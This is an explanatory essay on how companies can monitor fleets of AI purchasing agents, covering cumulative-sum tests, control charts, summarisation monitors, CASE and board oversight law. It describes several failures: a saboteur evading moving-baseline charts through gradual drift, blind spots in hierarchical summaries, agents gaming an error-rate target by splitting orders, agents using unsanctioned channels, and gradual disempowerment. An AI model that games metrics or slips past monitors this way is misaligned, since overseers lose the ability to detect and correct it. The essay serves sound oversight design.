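A manager who waits for the weekly total may notice a problem several days late. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, uses each day's figure and adds up small excesses from day to day. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes how hospitals use it to detect a decline in the results of surgery.

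The fleet expects 100 overpriced orders a day at the old rate and 120 at the new one. The manager picks a reference value between them. According to the lecture slides of Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the halfway point gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms, so the reference value here is 110. Each day the manager updates a running sum:

sum today = the larger of 0 and (sum yesterday + today's count − 110)

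If the daily counts for a week are 104, 98, 121, 117 and 125, the sum goes 0, 0, 11, 18, 33. A threshold of 30 would trigger an alarm on Friday. A rule that judged each day separately, with a limit of three standard deviations above the mean (about 130 orders), would raise no alarm all week.

The choice of threshold is a trade-off between delay and false alarms. For counts like these, a standard approximation gives roughly the following averages.

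| Alarm when the sum exceeds | Working days between false alarms | Working days to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1,400 | 3.7 |

Each extra day of delay makes false alarms about seven times rarer but lets through about 20 more overpriced orders than usual, so the manager can weigh those orders against the trouble of a pointless investigation. A day's delay does little harm if each overpriced order costs the company 50 euros, but it does much more if each error sends customer data to the wrong firm. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* describes another way to set the threshold, which is to fix the probability that a false alarm occurs before a chosen date.

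Comparisons between agents also need to account for what each agent buys. An agent that buys scarce components will overpay more often than one that buys paper, even if both do their jobs equally well. Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem because hospitals treat different patients in different numbers. A purchasing department can set a separate expected rate of overpayment for each type of purchase, but some types may then have too few orders for a small rise to show.

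### A baseline for work that keeps changing

The test also requires a baseline, the error rate that the manager accepts as normal. This is hard to set for agents because suppliers, prices and the agents' own instructions keep changing. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated this problem with five agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so even agents that were working properly had to change their answers. The researchers tracked the group's behaviour on a control chart, a graph with upper and lower limits calculated from past data. When they calculated the limits once, from an early period, normal learning soon set off repeated false alarms. The false alarms largely stopped when they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 rounds.

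However, a saboteur could exploit the moving baseline by changing an agent's behaviour gradually. Helm and colleagues made one agent give a planted response in up to 75% of its exchanges. When the agent reached that rate within 10 rounds, the chart showed a clear breach. When it took 800 rounds, the limits moved with the readings, which mostly stayed inside them, even though the other agents' answers became less accurate and did not recover. Under the assumptions of their proof, a moving baseline stops revealing any lasting shift once it contains only data from after the shift. A cumulative-sum test with a moving baseline has the same weakness.

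They conjecture that no monitor can both allow legitimate learning and catch every slow saboteur. They have not proved this, and their agents were much simpler than those a company would use. But ordinary drift can go undetected in the same way. Suppose that the share of overpriced orders rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, from 1.0% to 1.5% in 50 weeks. Each week has only about 12 more overpriced orders in 50,000 than the average of the previous four weeks, which is well within chance variation. A manager who also compares each week with the original baseline will see the rise within a few months. Whenever the rate goes outside the chart's limits, though, someone must decide whether the work changed for a good reason.

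Tests on language models give little support for watching one stream of output at a time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned its detection rules on one model and then applied them to conversations with two others. The cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of 18 conversations with planned drift for one model and 1 of 18 for the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations without drift. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a much better result, but for very large artificial drift. In a simulated company with 17 agents, its monitor flagged all seven agents with drift and none of the other ten. Even the least affected of the seven exceeded the alarm threshold more than threefold, whereas a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would be much harder to detect.

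Managers often have no exact count of errors to chart either. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that most monitoring of language-model applications measures the quality of outputs, often with another language model as the judge. An update to the judge could change the scores on the chart while the agents' work stayed the same, so the manager needs a record of changes to both the judge and the agents.

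### Faults that agents share and faults they pass on

If all 200 purchasing agents use the same model and instructions, an update can introduce the same fault into all of them overnight. If the fault spoils 1 order in 2,000, each agent makes the mistake about once in 40 working days. A buyer who sees it will reasonably treat it as a one-off, even though the 200 agents together make it five times a day. If the logs record the model version, a manager who sorts the cases by date, supplier and version can find that they all began with the update.

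Other faults pass from one agent to the next, because an agent may read another agent's notes, use its output or compete with it for the same stock. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, express the risk of a group of agents as:

group risk = sum of each agent's own risk + sum of the risks from pairs that interact + terms for larger groups

Testing agents one at a time does not measure how they interact. With 200 agents there are 19,900 possible pairs, and with 400 there are 79,800. Most pairs in a company will never interact, but the company has to know which ones do.

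Telukunta and colleagues describe a scenario assembled from separately documented failures. An agent that sorts IT alerts mistakes a harmless login for one made with a stolen password and records this conclusion in a data store that other agents consult. Those agents lock accounts and quarantine devices. Thousands of tickets arrive, each plausible, and the staff who handle them have no reason to suspect that a single error caused them all. A manager who tracks account lockouts per hour would at least see that something unusual was happening.

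Agents that interact can also develop habits that none of them shows alone. Telukunta and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents played repeated coordination games and developed shared conventions and collective biases. By analogy, purchasing agents that read each other's notes might all settle on one supplier, even if none would favour it alone.

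A useful quantity is *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. If *k* is below 1, an initial failure leads to 1/(1 − *k*) failures on average, counting the first, which is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the chain can continue until it runs out of agents to affect. Telukunta and colleagues propose keeping *k* below 1 even under the heaviest load. To estimate *k*, a company has to link each error to the one that caused it, which requires the joined transcripts that many systems do not keep. It also has to know the channels between agents. Telukunta and colleagues also propose making teams declare every shared channel before an agent goes live, but agents may find others, such as the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

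### Permissions and the list of agents

An agent's permissions can grow one reasonable request at a time. A purchasing agent might get access to supplier contracts in March, the right to create supplier accounts in June and the right to release small payments in September. It can then invent a supplier and pay it. Most companies would not let a single employee do both, and nobody decided to give the agent that combination of permissions. Each of its actions may look normal on its own. A manager can find the problem before any misuse by comparing the permissions each agent holds with those it has used recently, for example in the last three months, and by looking for dangerous combinations. This is difficult if agents share an account or use an employee's credentials.

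These comparisons all depend on knowing which agents exist. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) describes how departments set up AI systems independently until the company no longer knows which systems it has, what data they read or who acts through them. Microsoft and Google now sell tools for listing and controlling agents, but a company that uses several platforms still has to combine the lists. Sure, an independent researcher, is proposing a reference model and presents no field data on how common unregistered agents are.

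A manager can find unregistered agents by comparing the register with another list, such as the accounts that placed orders, the credentials that the IT department issued or the bills from the model's provider. If the register lists 200 purchasing agents but the purchasing system has received automated orders from 207 accounts, someone has to investigate the other seven, which may be forgotten tests, an employee's private experiment or something worse. The opposite discrepancy also matters, because a registered agent that has not acted for months may belong to a finished project and still have working credentials.

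Counting accounts would not reveal an unregistered agent that runs under an employee's account. Its pattern of work may still reveal it, for instance if one buyer appears to place 300 orders between two and three in the morning. But an agent that works at a human pace during office hours would not show such a pattern, so the inventory will probably always be incomplete.

### Dashboards, samples and summaries of summaries

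Managers cannot read the full records of a fleet, so they work from condensed versions. A dashboard can cover every order, but it shows only counts and averages of what somebody chose to measure, and an average can hide a serious local fault. For example, if one of the 200 agents overpays on 20% of its orders and the others on 0.9%, the fleet's rate is still 1.0%.

A sample keeps the full detail of a few cases. If a buyer reads a random 100 of each day's 10,000 orders, they have a 63% chance per day of seeing a fault that affects 1% of orders, and a 1% chance of finding a single harmful order. Small changes are also hard to detect in a sample. To separate an error rate of 1.2% from one of 1.0% by three standard deviations, the buyer would have to check about 22,000 orders, almost half of the week's total.

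Language models can now condense the text of the records as well as the numbers. Anthropic was already using one such method in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain that some misuse is visible only in aggregate. For example, a request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site, or it may be one of thousands from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

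The method has two stages. A model first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing typical interactions. It also assigns the pattern to a category of harm, which determines whether a person should review it. The reviewer reads the report and, if it seems to describe a violation, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

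Unlike a fixed list of checks, the model can report things nobody specified. Anthropic's monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not explicitly mention them.

| Method | What reaches the manager | What it discards | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Counts and averages for all orders | Reasons and circumstances | Anything nobody chose to measure; local faults inside a normal average |
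| Random sample | Full records of a few orders | All the other orders | Rare failures; small changes in a rate |
| Hierarchical summary | A written account of many runs | Exact wording and most figures | Details that seemed unimportant to the summarising model; patterns that cut across its groups |

The first-stage summaries did well in a test by Anthropic, which built the monitor. Its staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. These figures are averages over a varied sample. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would still get about 200 incomplete summaries a day. If the missing details were mostly in unusual runs, the summaries would be least complete where completeness matters most.

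Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second-stage reports are harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences, but they found the reports highly reliable. However, their reviewers went back to the original interactions mainly when a report suggested a violation, which is a good way to find false alarms but a much worse way to find harmful patterns that a report left out. A company could partly correct this by drawing some of its random checks from groups that the monitor considered harmless.

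Anthropic built the method to detect misuse by its customers, so a company that applies it to its own agents has to decide how to group the runs. If each report covers one agent, and 200 agents have each sent one unnecessary order to the same supplier, every report will look normal. Reports grouped by supplier would show the pattern, but might miss an agent that makes a different mistake with every supplier. It therefore makes sense to group and summarise the same runs in more than one way.

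### When the figure improves and the work gets worse

Condensed figures also become less reliable when managers turn them into targets, because agents, like people, then have a reason to influence them. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 orders the agents place each day are overpriced, and the head of purchasing instructs them to keep this share, now 1.0%, below 0.9%. The agents start splitting 2,500 large, correctly priced orders in two each day. The company then places 12,500 orders a day, of which 100 are overpriced, so the share falls to 0.8%. It overpays as often as before and also pays for 2,500 more deliveries a day. The agents could also meet the target by choosing cheap goods of poor quality, and the cost would appear months later as returns and repairs.

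The agents can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because they are following the instruction as given. A cumulative-sum test on the overpriced share would not help, because the share is falling. The manager could notice the first trick from the number of orders and the second from the rate of returns, so it helps to watch figures that the same shortcut would make worse. It also helps to read some full records, which a target for the average cannot distort. The danger increases when the measured figure determines how much freedom the agents get, as with the "error budgets" that some engineers use.

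### Ashby's law and the variety inequality

Telukunta and colleagues try to state how much assistance human overseers need to keep up with a fleet of agents. They start from the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Variety means the number of different states or behaviours a system can produce. Under this law, a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. If twelve kinds of failure each need a different remedy and the overseer has three of those remedies, nine kinds will go uncorrected.

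The paper first gives the law in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) that of the oversight system. H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains once the oversight system's actions are known. With the standard definitions, this inequality always holds, because the right-hand side is the information that A and O share, which can never exceed the information in either. Even an overseer who never does anything satisfies it, since both sides are then zero. To make it a real requirement, one would have to replace H(A | O) with a fixed amount of uncertainty that the organisation is willing to tolerate.

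Their second inequality is the one they want companies to use:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

V stands for variety, and G is the gain from tools that extend human oversight, such as those that sort cases automatically, summarise them or escalate only the exceptions. The condition has to hold when the agents' behaviour is most varied. Telukunta and colleagues call it a testable engineering condition and would forbid a company to deploy agents if it isn't met. They also argue that automating deployment makes the problem worse, because the number of agents grows quickly while the overseers' capacity stays the same.

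Unlike the first inequality, this one can fail, but whether it does depends on how one counts kinds of behaviour, even when the agents and the buyer stay the same. Suppose a buyer can handle 10 kinds of situation and software multiplies this by 5, to 50. If the company divides orders into "acceptable" and "overpriced", there are two kinds of behaviour and the inequality holds easily. If it distinguishes 500 suppliers and 20 price bands, there are 10,000 kinds and the inequality fails badly. If it counts every combination of what 200 agents might do at the same moment, with ten options each, there are 10 to the power of 200 kinds and no tool could suffice.

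Ashby's law suggests that the distinctions that should count are those that require different responses. One response may deal with many kinds of failure. An overseer can halt an agent without knowing which mistake it was about to make, although the repair afterwards may require more specific knowledge. A company could therefore list the situations that need different handling and check whether it has someone who can handle each one. This exercise is sensible, but it produces a list of gaps, and multiplying a person's variety by a gain adds nothing to that list.

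A company can measure workload more easily. If software flags 60 orders an hour at the busiest time and each takes five minutes to check, the company needs five buyers. If better sorting reduces the flags to 12, it needs one, and G in this narrow sense is 5. The calculation would show when a department is plainly too small, but it doesn't measure how varied the cases are or how well the buyers judge them. Telukunta and colleagues concede that quantities such as behavioural entropy are hard to estimate precisely in real use, and leave better methods to future work. The law is a helpful reminder that a few managers with a single approve button cannot control a varied fleet, but the inequality cannot yet show whether a particular company has enough oversight.

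### The CASE framework's evidence on failures, tools and deployments

The inequality is part of a wider scheme in which CASE assigns a discipline to each of four layers: control theory to the individual agent, complex adaptive systems theory to groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics to teams of people and agents, and engineering operations to the automated fleet. These layers classify what an organisation has to govern, so they do not match the operational, management and strategic levels, which classify who is watching and with what information. A head of purchasing, for example, might need evidence about all four layers.

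Telukunta and colleagues support the scheme with three studies in which they coded public evidence from the web using categories from their own framework. They say they fixed their hypotheses before coding, and they report two failed predictions, which counts in their favour.

The study of failures screened 363 candidates and kept 62 documented incidents, mostly from the AI Incident Database, company reports and researchers' disclosures. A language model extracted each case's features. Fixed rules then assigned each case a main layer, the earliest one that could have stopped the failure, and any contributing layers. The claim that most failures cross layers is based on the 51 incidents (82%) that had at least one contributing layer. This does not mean that 82% of failures involved several levels of management.

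The reliability checks give the 82% figure little support. The same model coded the cases twice with differently worded instructions, and its main codes agreed well (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A model from another company agreed less well, with a kappa of 0.64. Both kappas concern the main code, including whether a case belonged in the study. The 82% depends on the contributing layers, and on average only 17% of the layers named by either company's model were named by both. The paper's first author resolved the disagreements. The direction of the finding is plausible, since serious failures usually have several causes, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

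The main codes contrast with the 82% figure, as the individual agent was the main layer in 52 incidents (84%) and interaction between agents in only 7. Telukunta and colleagues had expected the main layer to be outside the individual agent more often. They point out that the earliest-layer rule makes the individual agent more likely to be coded as the main layer, and that few companies yet run large groups of agents. Interaction was a main or contributing layer in 27% of incidents.

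The study of tools used the public documentation of 22 products for controlling, monitoring or coordinating agents. None fully covered interaction between agents, even though "full" coverage required only one of the paper's listed types of mechanism to appear in operational detail. Only three covered it partly, while half of the products fully covered the individual agent. A product may do more or less than its documentation describes, but standard monitoring software may not show a manager how one agent's error reaches another.

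The third study scored 35 company deployments from published case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. All 35 fell into the lowest of five maturity bands. The scoring rule makes this outcome likely because 60% of the score comes from a company's weakest layer, and anything a company had not publicly documented counted as absent. None of the 35 had published evidence of controls on interaction between agents, so each scored zero on that layer. Companies have little reason to publish such details, and some may have built their own tools.

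Telukunta and colleagues treat the scores as lower bounds for this reason, but they doubt that secrecy explains the zeros, because the study of tools found almost none for sale. They also accept that both results may reflect how few companies run enough interacting agents to want such tools. They calculate that 30 of the 35 deployments could reach the next band with only a first step on interaction, such as a register of which agents share data and one measure of the whole fleet's behaviour.

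## What the strategic level can detect: purpose, total exposure and dependence

Executives and directors usually learn about the agents from information that other people have already selected, added up and interpreted, so they are badly placed to catch a single wrong order. But they know the organisation's plans, how large a loss it could withstand and a good deal about the world outside, and some failures are recognisable only to someone who knows these things.

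### What reaches the boardroom

Directors work mostly from papers that management prepares before each meeting. Periodic reports give totals, such as spending, savings and the number of tasks the agents completed. Risk indicators are figures with a threshold, such as the number of blocked payments in a month. Internal auditors report whether a sample of the work followed policy. Between meetings, directors receive incident notices if someone lower down thinks an event is serious enough. Directors also read the news, talk to customers and sit on other companies' boards, so they may hear of a supplier's troubles before the purchasing department does.

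Apart from the outside news, all of this depends on what someone else chose to measure or pass on. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, illustrates how selective that choice can be. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a large American ice cream maker, and an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in which three people died. According to the allegations, inspectors found dripping condensation and other faults in the company's plants from 2009 onwards, and tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Management had these results, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings do not mention them. The minutes do record a good report from the state's environmental regulator and a sanitation audit that "went well". The board first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the company began recalling products.

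Reports on agents could become just as one-sided even if nobody means to hide anything. A manager who believes a problem is under control has little reason to take it to the board, and an agent's successes are easier to put on a slide than its near misses.

### Judgements that need the organisation's plans and accounts

Whether a task still serves the organisation's aims can depend on plans that few people know about. Suppose the executives of the company with 200 purchasing agents secretly decide to stop making one of its products next spring. The agents keep buying parts for it and may sign a two-year contract because the price is excellent. The buyers and the head of purchasing do not object because they expect the company to keep making the product. Only the executives can compare the contract with the plan, and they will do so only if somebody tells them about the contract.

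Total exposure is the most the organisation could lose or owe at one time. The purchasing system caps each order at 5,000 euros, but at 10,000 orders a day the agents can still commit up to 50 million euros a day. If the average order is 400 euros, normal spending is 4 million a day, less than a twelfth of what the cap allows.

Exposure may also be spread over several departments. The company might have paid a firm 4 million euros in advance for parts, be owed 3 million for sales to the same firm, and have guaranteed 5 million of the firm's bank debt. Each department head sees only one of these amounts. A finance department can add them up and find that the firm's collapse could cost 12 million, but executives and directors have to judge whether that is too much, given the company's reserves and its other risks.

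Most companies also depend on another company's model to run their agents. The law firm A&O Shearman places most businesses in a "squeezed middle" between the vendors they rely on and the customers they serve. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) reports that the United States government recently imposed ad hoc restrictions on certain advanced models, prompting businesses worldwide to reassess their exposure. China is considering export controls on its open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can currently download. A company that already has a copy could probably keep running it, but might not get the next version.

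Daily records don't show this dependence, because orders go through normally until the model becomes unavailable, but a simple calculation does. If a buyer needs five minutes to place an order by hand, 10,000 orders would take 104 buyers a full working day. A company that has kept eight buyers could place fewer than 8% of them in that time. Dividing the agents equally between two models from unrelated providers would halve the work left over if one provider failed, but that work would still require 52 buyers. The company would also have to test and monitor both models. Whether this is worth the expense depends on how long the business could survive without new supplies. The head of purchasing may be able to estimate that, but has no authority to decide whether to accept the expense.

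### A supplier's share rises from 20% to 70%

Problems are hardest for the lower levels to detect when no individual order is wrong. At the start of a quarter, the purchasing agents send 20% of their orders to one supplier. Their instructions favour low prices and quick confirmation, and this supplier quotes 2% less than its rivals and confirms within seconds. Sixty-five working days later, it receives 70% of the orders. Each order is correctly priced, below the cap and placed with an approved supplier.

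At the operational level, an agent that used to send this supplier 10 of its 50 daily orders now sends it 35. A buyer or an automatic reviewer who checks any of these orders finds no fault with it. Reviewing whole runs does not help, because in each run the agent compares offers sensibly and makes a sensible choice. An internal auditor who tests a sample of orders against the purchasing policy would also report no problems.

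The head of purchasing has the evidence. By the end of the first week the supplier is getting about 385 more orders a day than before, almost ten times the standard deviation of 40 that chance would produce if orders were independent. A chart of its share would make the change obvious. But with hundreds of suppliers, shares move all the time for good reasons, such as a new price list or a seasonal product. This change also looks like good work, because it saves the company 40,000 euros a day and many purchasing departments deliberately buy from fewer suppliers to get better terms. The management level has no standard that makes 70% too much, which is one of the four conditions for detecting a failure, so nobody has the job of checking.

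Such a standard has to come from the question of what would happen if the supplier failed. Let *s* be its share of the company's supplies, and suppose the other suppliers could quickly increase their deliveries by a fraction *g*. Then:

missing share of supplies = 1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*), or zero if the result is negative

The table assumes that *g* is 25% and that the supplier's share rises steadily.

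| Supplier's share | Working day on which it reaches that share | Supplies missing if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | None |
| 30% | 13 | 12.5% |
| 40% | 26 | 25% |
| 55% | 46 | 44% |
| 70% | 65 | 62.5% |

If the company could survive for a few months with a quarter of its supplies missing, the limit should be 40%. The calculation is slightly pessimistic, because suppliers that have just lost orders may have idle capacity for a while, though they will probably cut staff or find other customers later.

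Even if the supplier never fails, it could raise its prices by 10% once it has 70% of the orders, which would cost the company about 280,000 euros a day. The buyers would notice the increase at once, but the company could no longer move most of its orders elsewhere. It could have switched suppliers if this one had held only 20% of the orders.

Setting the limit requires information from several places. The head of purchasing probably knows best how quickly the other suppliers could deliver more. How long the company could survive a shortage depends on its cash, its contracts with customers and its other risks. The limit also depends on whether the supplier is likely to fail or a competitor is about to buy it, which is the kind of external information that Gorry and Morton associated with strategic planning.

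### What remains after the company sets a limit

An obvious objection to treating this as a task for executives is that it becomes routine once the head of purchasing has a limit of 40%. A report could flag the supplier on the 26th working day, almost eight weeks before the end of the quarter, or the purchasing system could refuse further orders. Either would work better than relying on a board that meets four times a year.

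The objection is right, and it applies far beyond suppliers. Once the strategic level has foreseen a danger and described it in measurable terms, it can and usually should delegate the detection, though this doesn't cover dangers nobody has foreseen. The strategic level still has to decide which quantities need a limit and how strict each limit should be, and to reconsider both when circumstances change.

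Agents' orders could become concentrated by country, port, bank, currency or contract term as well as by supplier, and a company cannot set limits for all of these in advance. Two suppliers with 35% each may both buy from one factory, in which case a limit on each supplier's share would not reveal the dependence. Limiting every such quantity would cause so many false alarms that detailed monitoring would become unworkable. Somebody has to choose which ones to limit, and the best choice depends on plans and outside events.

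Directors are not necessarily good at noticing the unforeseen. They have broader information and more authority than a head of purchasing, but less time and less knowledge of the work. A buyer who has dealt with suppliers for twenty years may be the first to feel uneasy about one that has become indispensable. Directors are better placed to judge whether that unease matters, provided they hear about it.

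### The paradox of strategic controls

Management theorists had recommended formal systems for this purpose for decades. *The Development of a Strategic Control Framework* (Durden, 2001) defines strategic control as monitoring strategic progress, together with policies for achieving strategic goals, generally using non-financial measures. In 1987 Schreyögg and Steinmann proposed a model with three parts. Premise control checks whether the assumptions behind a strategy still hold, implementation control checks whether its steps are going as intended, and strategic surveillance searches broadly for threats that nobody has specified. Preble later added special alerts for sudden events.

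In the supplier case, the company's purchasing policy assumes the company can replace any supplier within a few weeks. Someone who tested that premise every month would see it becoming false, even if they had never thought of a concentration limit. Premise control can therefore catch some dangers that nobody has named, but only if they contradict a written assumption.

Yet when Goold and Quinn (1990) compared the theory with the evidence in *The paradox of strategic controls*, they found that few companies had a strategic control system. They attribute this to four practical difficulties. A company has to allow for uncertainty, so it cannot hold managers rigidly to a plan that events may overtake. It has to find strategic goals that motivate managers, but "keep several suppliers available" is less tangible than a cost saving. The system should assist managers' judgement rather than replace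 it. It should also strengthen confidence between the levels of management, but new measures from head office may easily weaken it.

The third difficulty is especially relevant to agents. Goold and Quinn warned that a few key variables will inevitably leave out much that a skilful manager would find relevant. The strategy scholar Henry Mintzberg, whom Durden also quotes, saw a similar danger in spelling out a strategy too clearly, because it becomes part of the organisation's habits and is then hard to change. An agent's written instructions could have the same effect, since the agent will keep following them after the reasons for them no longer apply.

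Later research qualified the finding but did not overturn it. A decade later, Durden's review still found minimal adoption in surveys of American and European companies. The exceptions came mainly from Asia, where one study described effective strategic control systems at Japanese firms and another linked strong formal controls to high performance at Korean multinationals. A study of the car and computer industries in four countries found that companies with a strategy based on quality tended to adopt the recommended practices, but its evidence that matching controls to strategy improves performance was mixed.

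According to Martin's summary of a 2003 article by Ittner and Larcker, more and more companies were using non-financial measures, but few gained the potential benefits because they failed to identify, analyse and act on the right ones. Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003), in *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, found that balanced scorecards, which combine financial and non-financial measures, were associated with greater satisfaction with the measurement system but had almost no association with economic performance. This suggests that how much directors like a board's dashboard is a poor way to judge it.

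Research on how executives use ordinary controls is more encouraging. Simons (1991), in *Strategic Orientation and Top Management Attention to Control Systems*, studied 30 American health-care businesses and found that top managers used selected control systems interactively to follow the uncertainties they considered strategic, rather than spreading their attention evenly over all the figures. A chief executive who discussed the agents' choice of suppliers with the head of purchasing every month would be doing something similar, and might learn more than from a longer report.

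The low adoption of formal systems also may not have mattered much while people did the work. A buyer who sent most orders to one supplier would probably have mentioned it to a colleague, and an executive could have heard about it informally. An agent normally reports only what its instructions ask for. If a company replaces most of its buyers with agents, it loses some of the informal warnings that had made up for the missing system. Goold and Quinn's evidence is too old to test this, but it suggests companies should not assume they already have a formal alternative.

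### What Delaware law asks of directors

Company law provides one outside standard for what boards should know. Delaware's is the most influential in the United States because so many large companies are incorporated there. In the Caremark case of 1996, the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. As the lawyers Mentzel and Barney explain, this includes ensuring that the company has a reporting system whose concept and design are adequate to bring appropriate information to the board in good time. Directors can breach the duty by not trying to set up such a system, or by having one but ignoring red flags that come to their attention.

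Plaintiffs seldom succeed with such claims. Mondaq (2021) cites a judge's description of them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law". The lower court dismissed the Blue Bell case because it thought the shareholder was really complaining about how well the company's controls worked. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for it at meetings and no rule that management must report on it. Since the company made only ice cream, food safety was central to its survival. Strine concluded that these facts, if true, supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to set up board-level reporting. Controls within the plants and reports to management were not a substitute for reporting to the board.

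Law firms soon pointed out the decision's limits. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) said the decision was not a "sea change" and stressed that directors' duty is to try in good faith to put a reasonable system in place. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) noted that a claim still fails if it alleges only that the reporting system was ineffective.

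The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) involved both kinds of breach. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, to its redesigned 737 to compensate for a balance problem. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the court found it adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the first and the second. Those warnings included media reports, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), so the directors could not rely on their own company's failure to tell them. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports that the case settled for that amount. This ruling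 and the Blue Bell one decided only that the lawsuits could continue, not that the directors were liable.

None of these decisions concerns AI agents, so applying them to agents requires inference. If the company's survival or its customers' safety depends on work done by agents, a board that receives no reports about that work would resemble Blue Bell's. Good monitoring by engineers and managers might not protect the directors, because the duty requires information to reach the board. A news story about another company's agents causing serious harm with the same software could arguably count as a red flag.

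However, the duty requires much less than effective detection. A board that discusses a serious report on its agents every quarter has very probably made the required effort, even if the report never mentions suppliers' shares. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases also involved deaths and a product whose safety was central to the business. Dependence on one supplier of ordinary parts is a more common commercial risk, and it is far from clear that a court would hold directors responsible for missing it. The law gives boards a reason to arrange reports on their most important agents, but little guidance on what the reports should contain.

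### What boards know about their own agents

There is little evidence of how much directors know, and most of it is indirect. A&O Shearman reports that in a survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries by the consultancy KPMG, only 11% said their organisations were turning AI into measurable results at scale. Of this group (about 230 people), over 80% said they had the governance in place to manage AI risk at scale, including board-level coverage of AI.

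These answers do not measure what directors know about agents, because a board can discuss AI at every meeting without learning how many agents the company runs or what commitments they are allowed to make on its behalf. The respondents were senior leaders rating their own organisations, and those who consider their AI projects successful may also rate their governance generously. The survey cannot show whether good governance leads to good results or the reverse. KPMG also advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest in linking the two.

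Surveys would be more informative if researchers asked directors factual questions, such as which model most of the company's agents use and how long the business could operate without it, and checked the answers against company records. If most directors could not answer, the share of boards with AI on the agenda would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

A&O Shearman advises boards to make AI a recurring agenda item and to ask for metrics on critical uses and an account of how management is implementing controls. It also warns that moving too slowly is among the biggest risks a company faces. The firm sells this kind of advice and gives no evidence that boards that follow it detect more. Its suggestion to concentrate on commercially significant and higher-risk uses is still sensible, given how little time directors have. But that focus might leave out the purchasing agents, since each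 of their orders is small.

### Decisions that pass to agents one step at a time

A company can hand over an important decision to AI agents without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose in January the agents propose a supplier for each order and a buyer makes the choice. By April the buyers have accepted 98% of the proposals, so the head of purchasing lets the agents choose for orders below 500 euros. In July the limit goes up to 5,000 euros. In October three buyers leave and the company doesn't replace them. Each step is reasonable and too small to take to the board. By the end of the year, agents choose nearly all the company's suppliers, but the board's policy may still be based on the assumption that experienced buyers do.

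The lower levels can observe each step, but they have little reason to object to their combined effect. The head of purchasing authorised the changes and can point to lower costs. An executive could notice the transfer by tracking the share of spending for which a person chose the supplier. In this example, that share falls from 100% to almost nothing in a year. Few financial reports would include it, because it doesn't measure cost or profit.

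Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, expect this kind of transfer to go much further. They compare a company's strategy to designing a car, its business model to the car itself and its tactics to driving it. Companies have so far used AI mostly for tactics, but Bohnsack and de Wet argue that agents could run and adapt large parts of the business model. They cite Swan AI, an Israeli start-up whose three founders aim for $30 million in annual recurring revenue with more than twenty agents and no further employees, and the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, who told staff to ask whether AI could do a job before hiring someone for it. Their evidence is largely one start-up's account of its plans and an imagined future for the airline Ryanair, so it illustrates what could happen but doesn't show how common it is.

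*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument about society as a whole. Institutions, including companies, have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. Competition may push them to replace people with AI in one area after another, until the people nominally in charge have little influence. This can happen without any agent disobeying or deceiving anyone. Inside a company, the equivalent would be a board that still approves the purchasing policy every year while the agents' accumulated choices determine what the company can buy and from whom.

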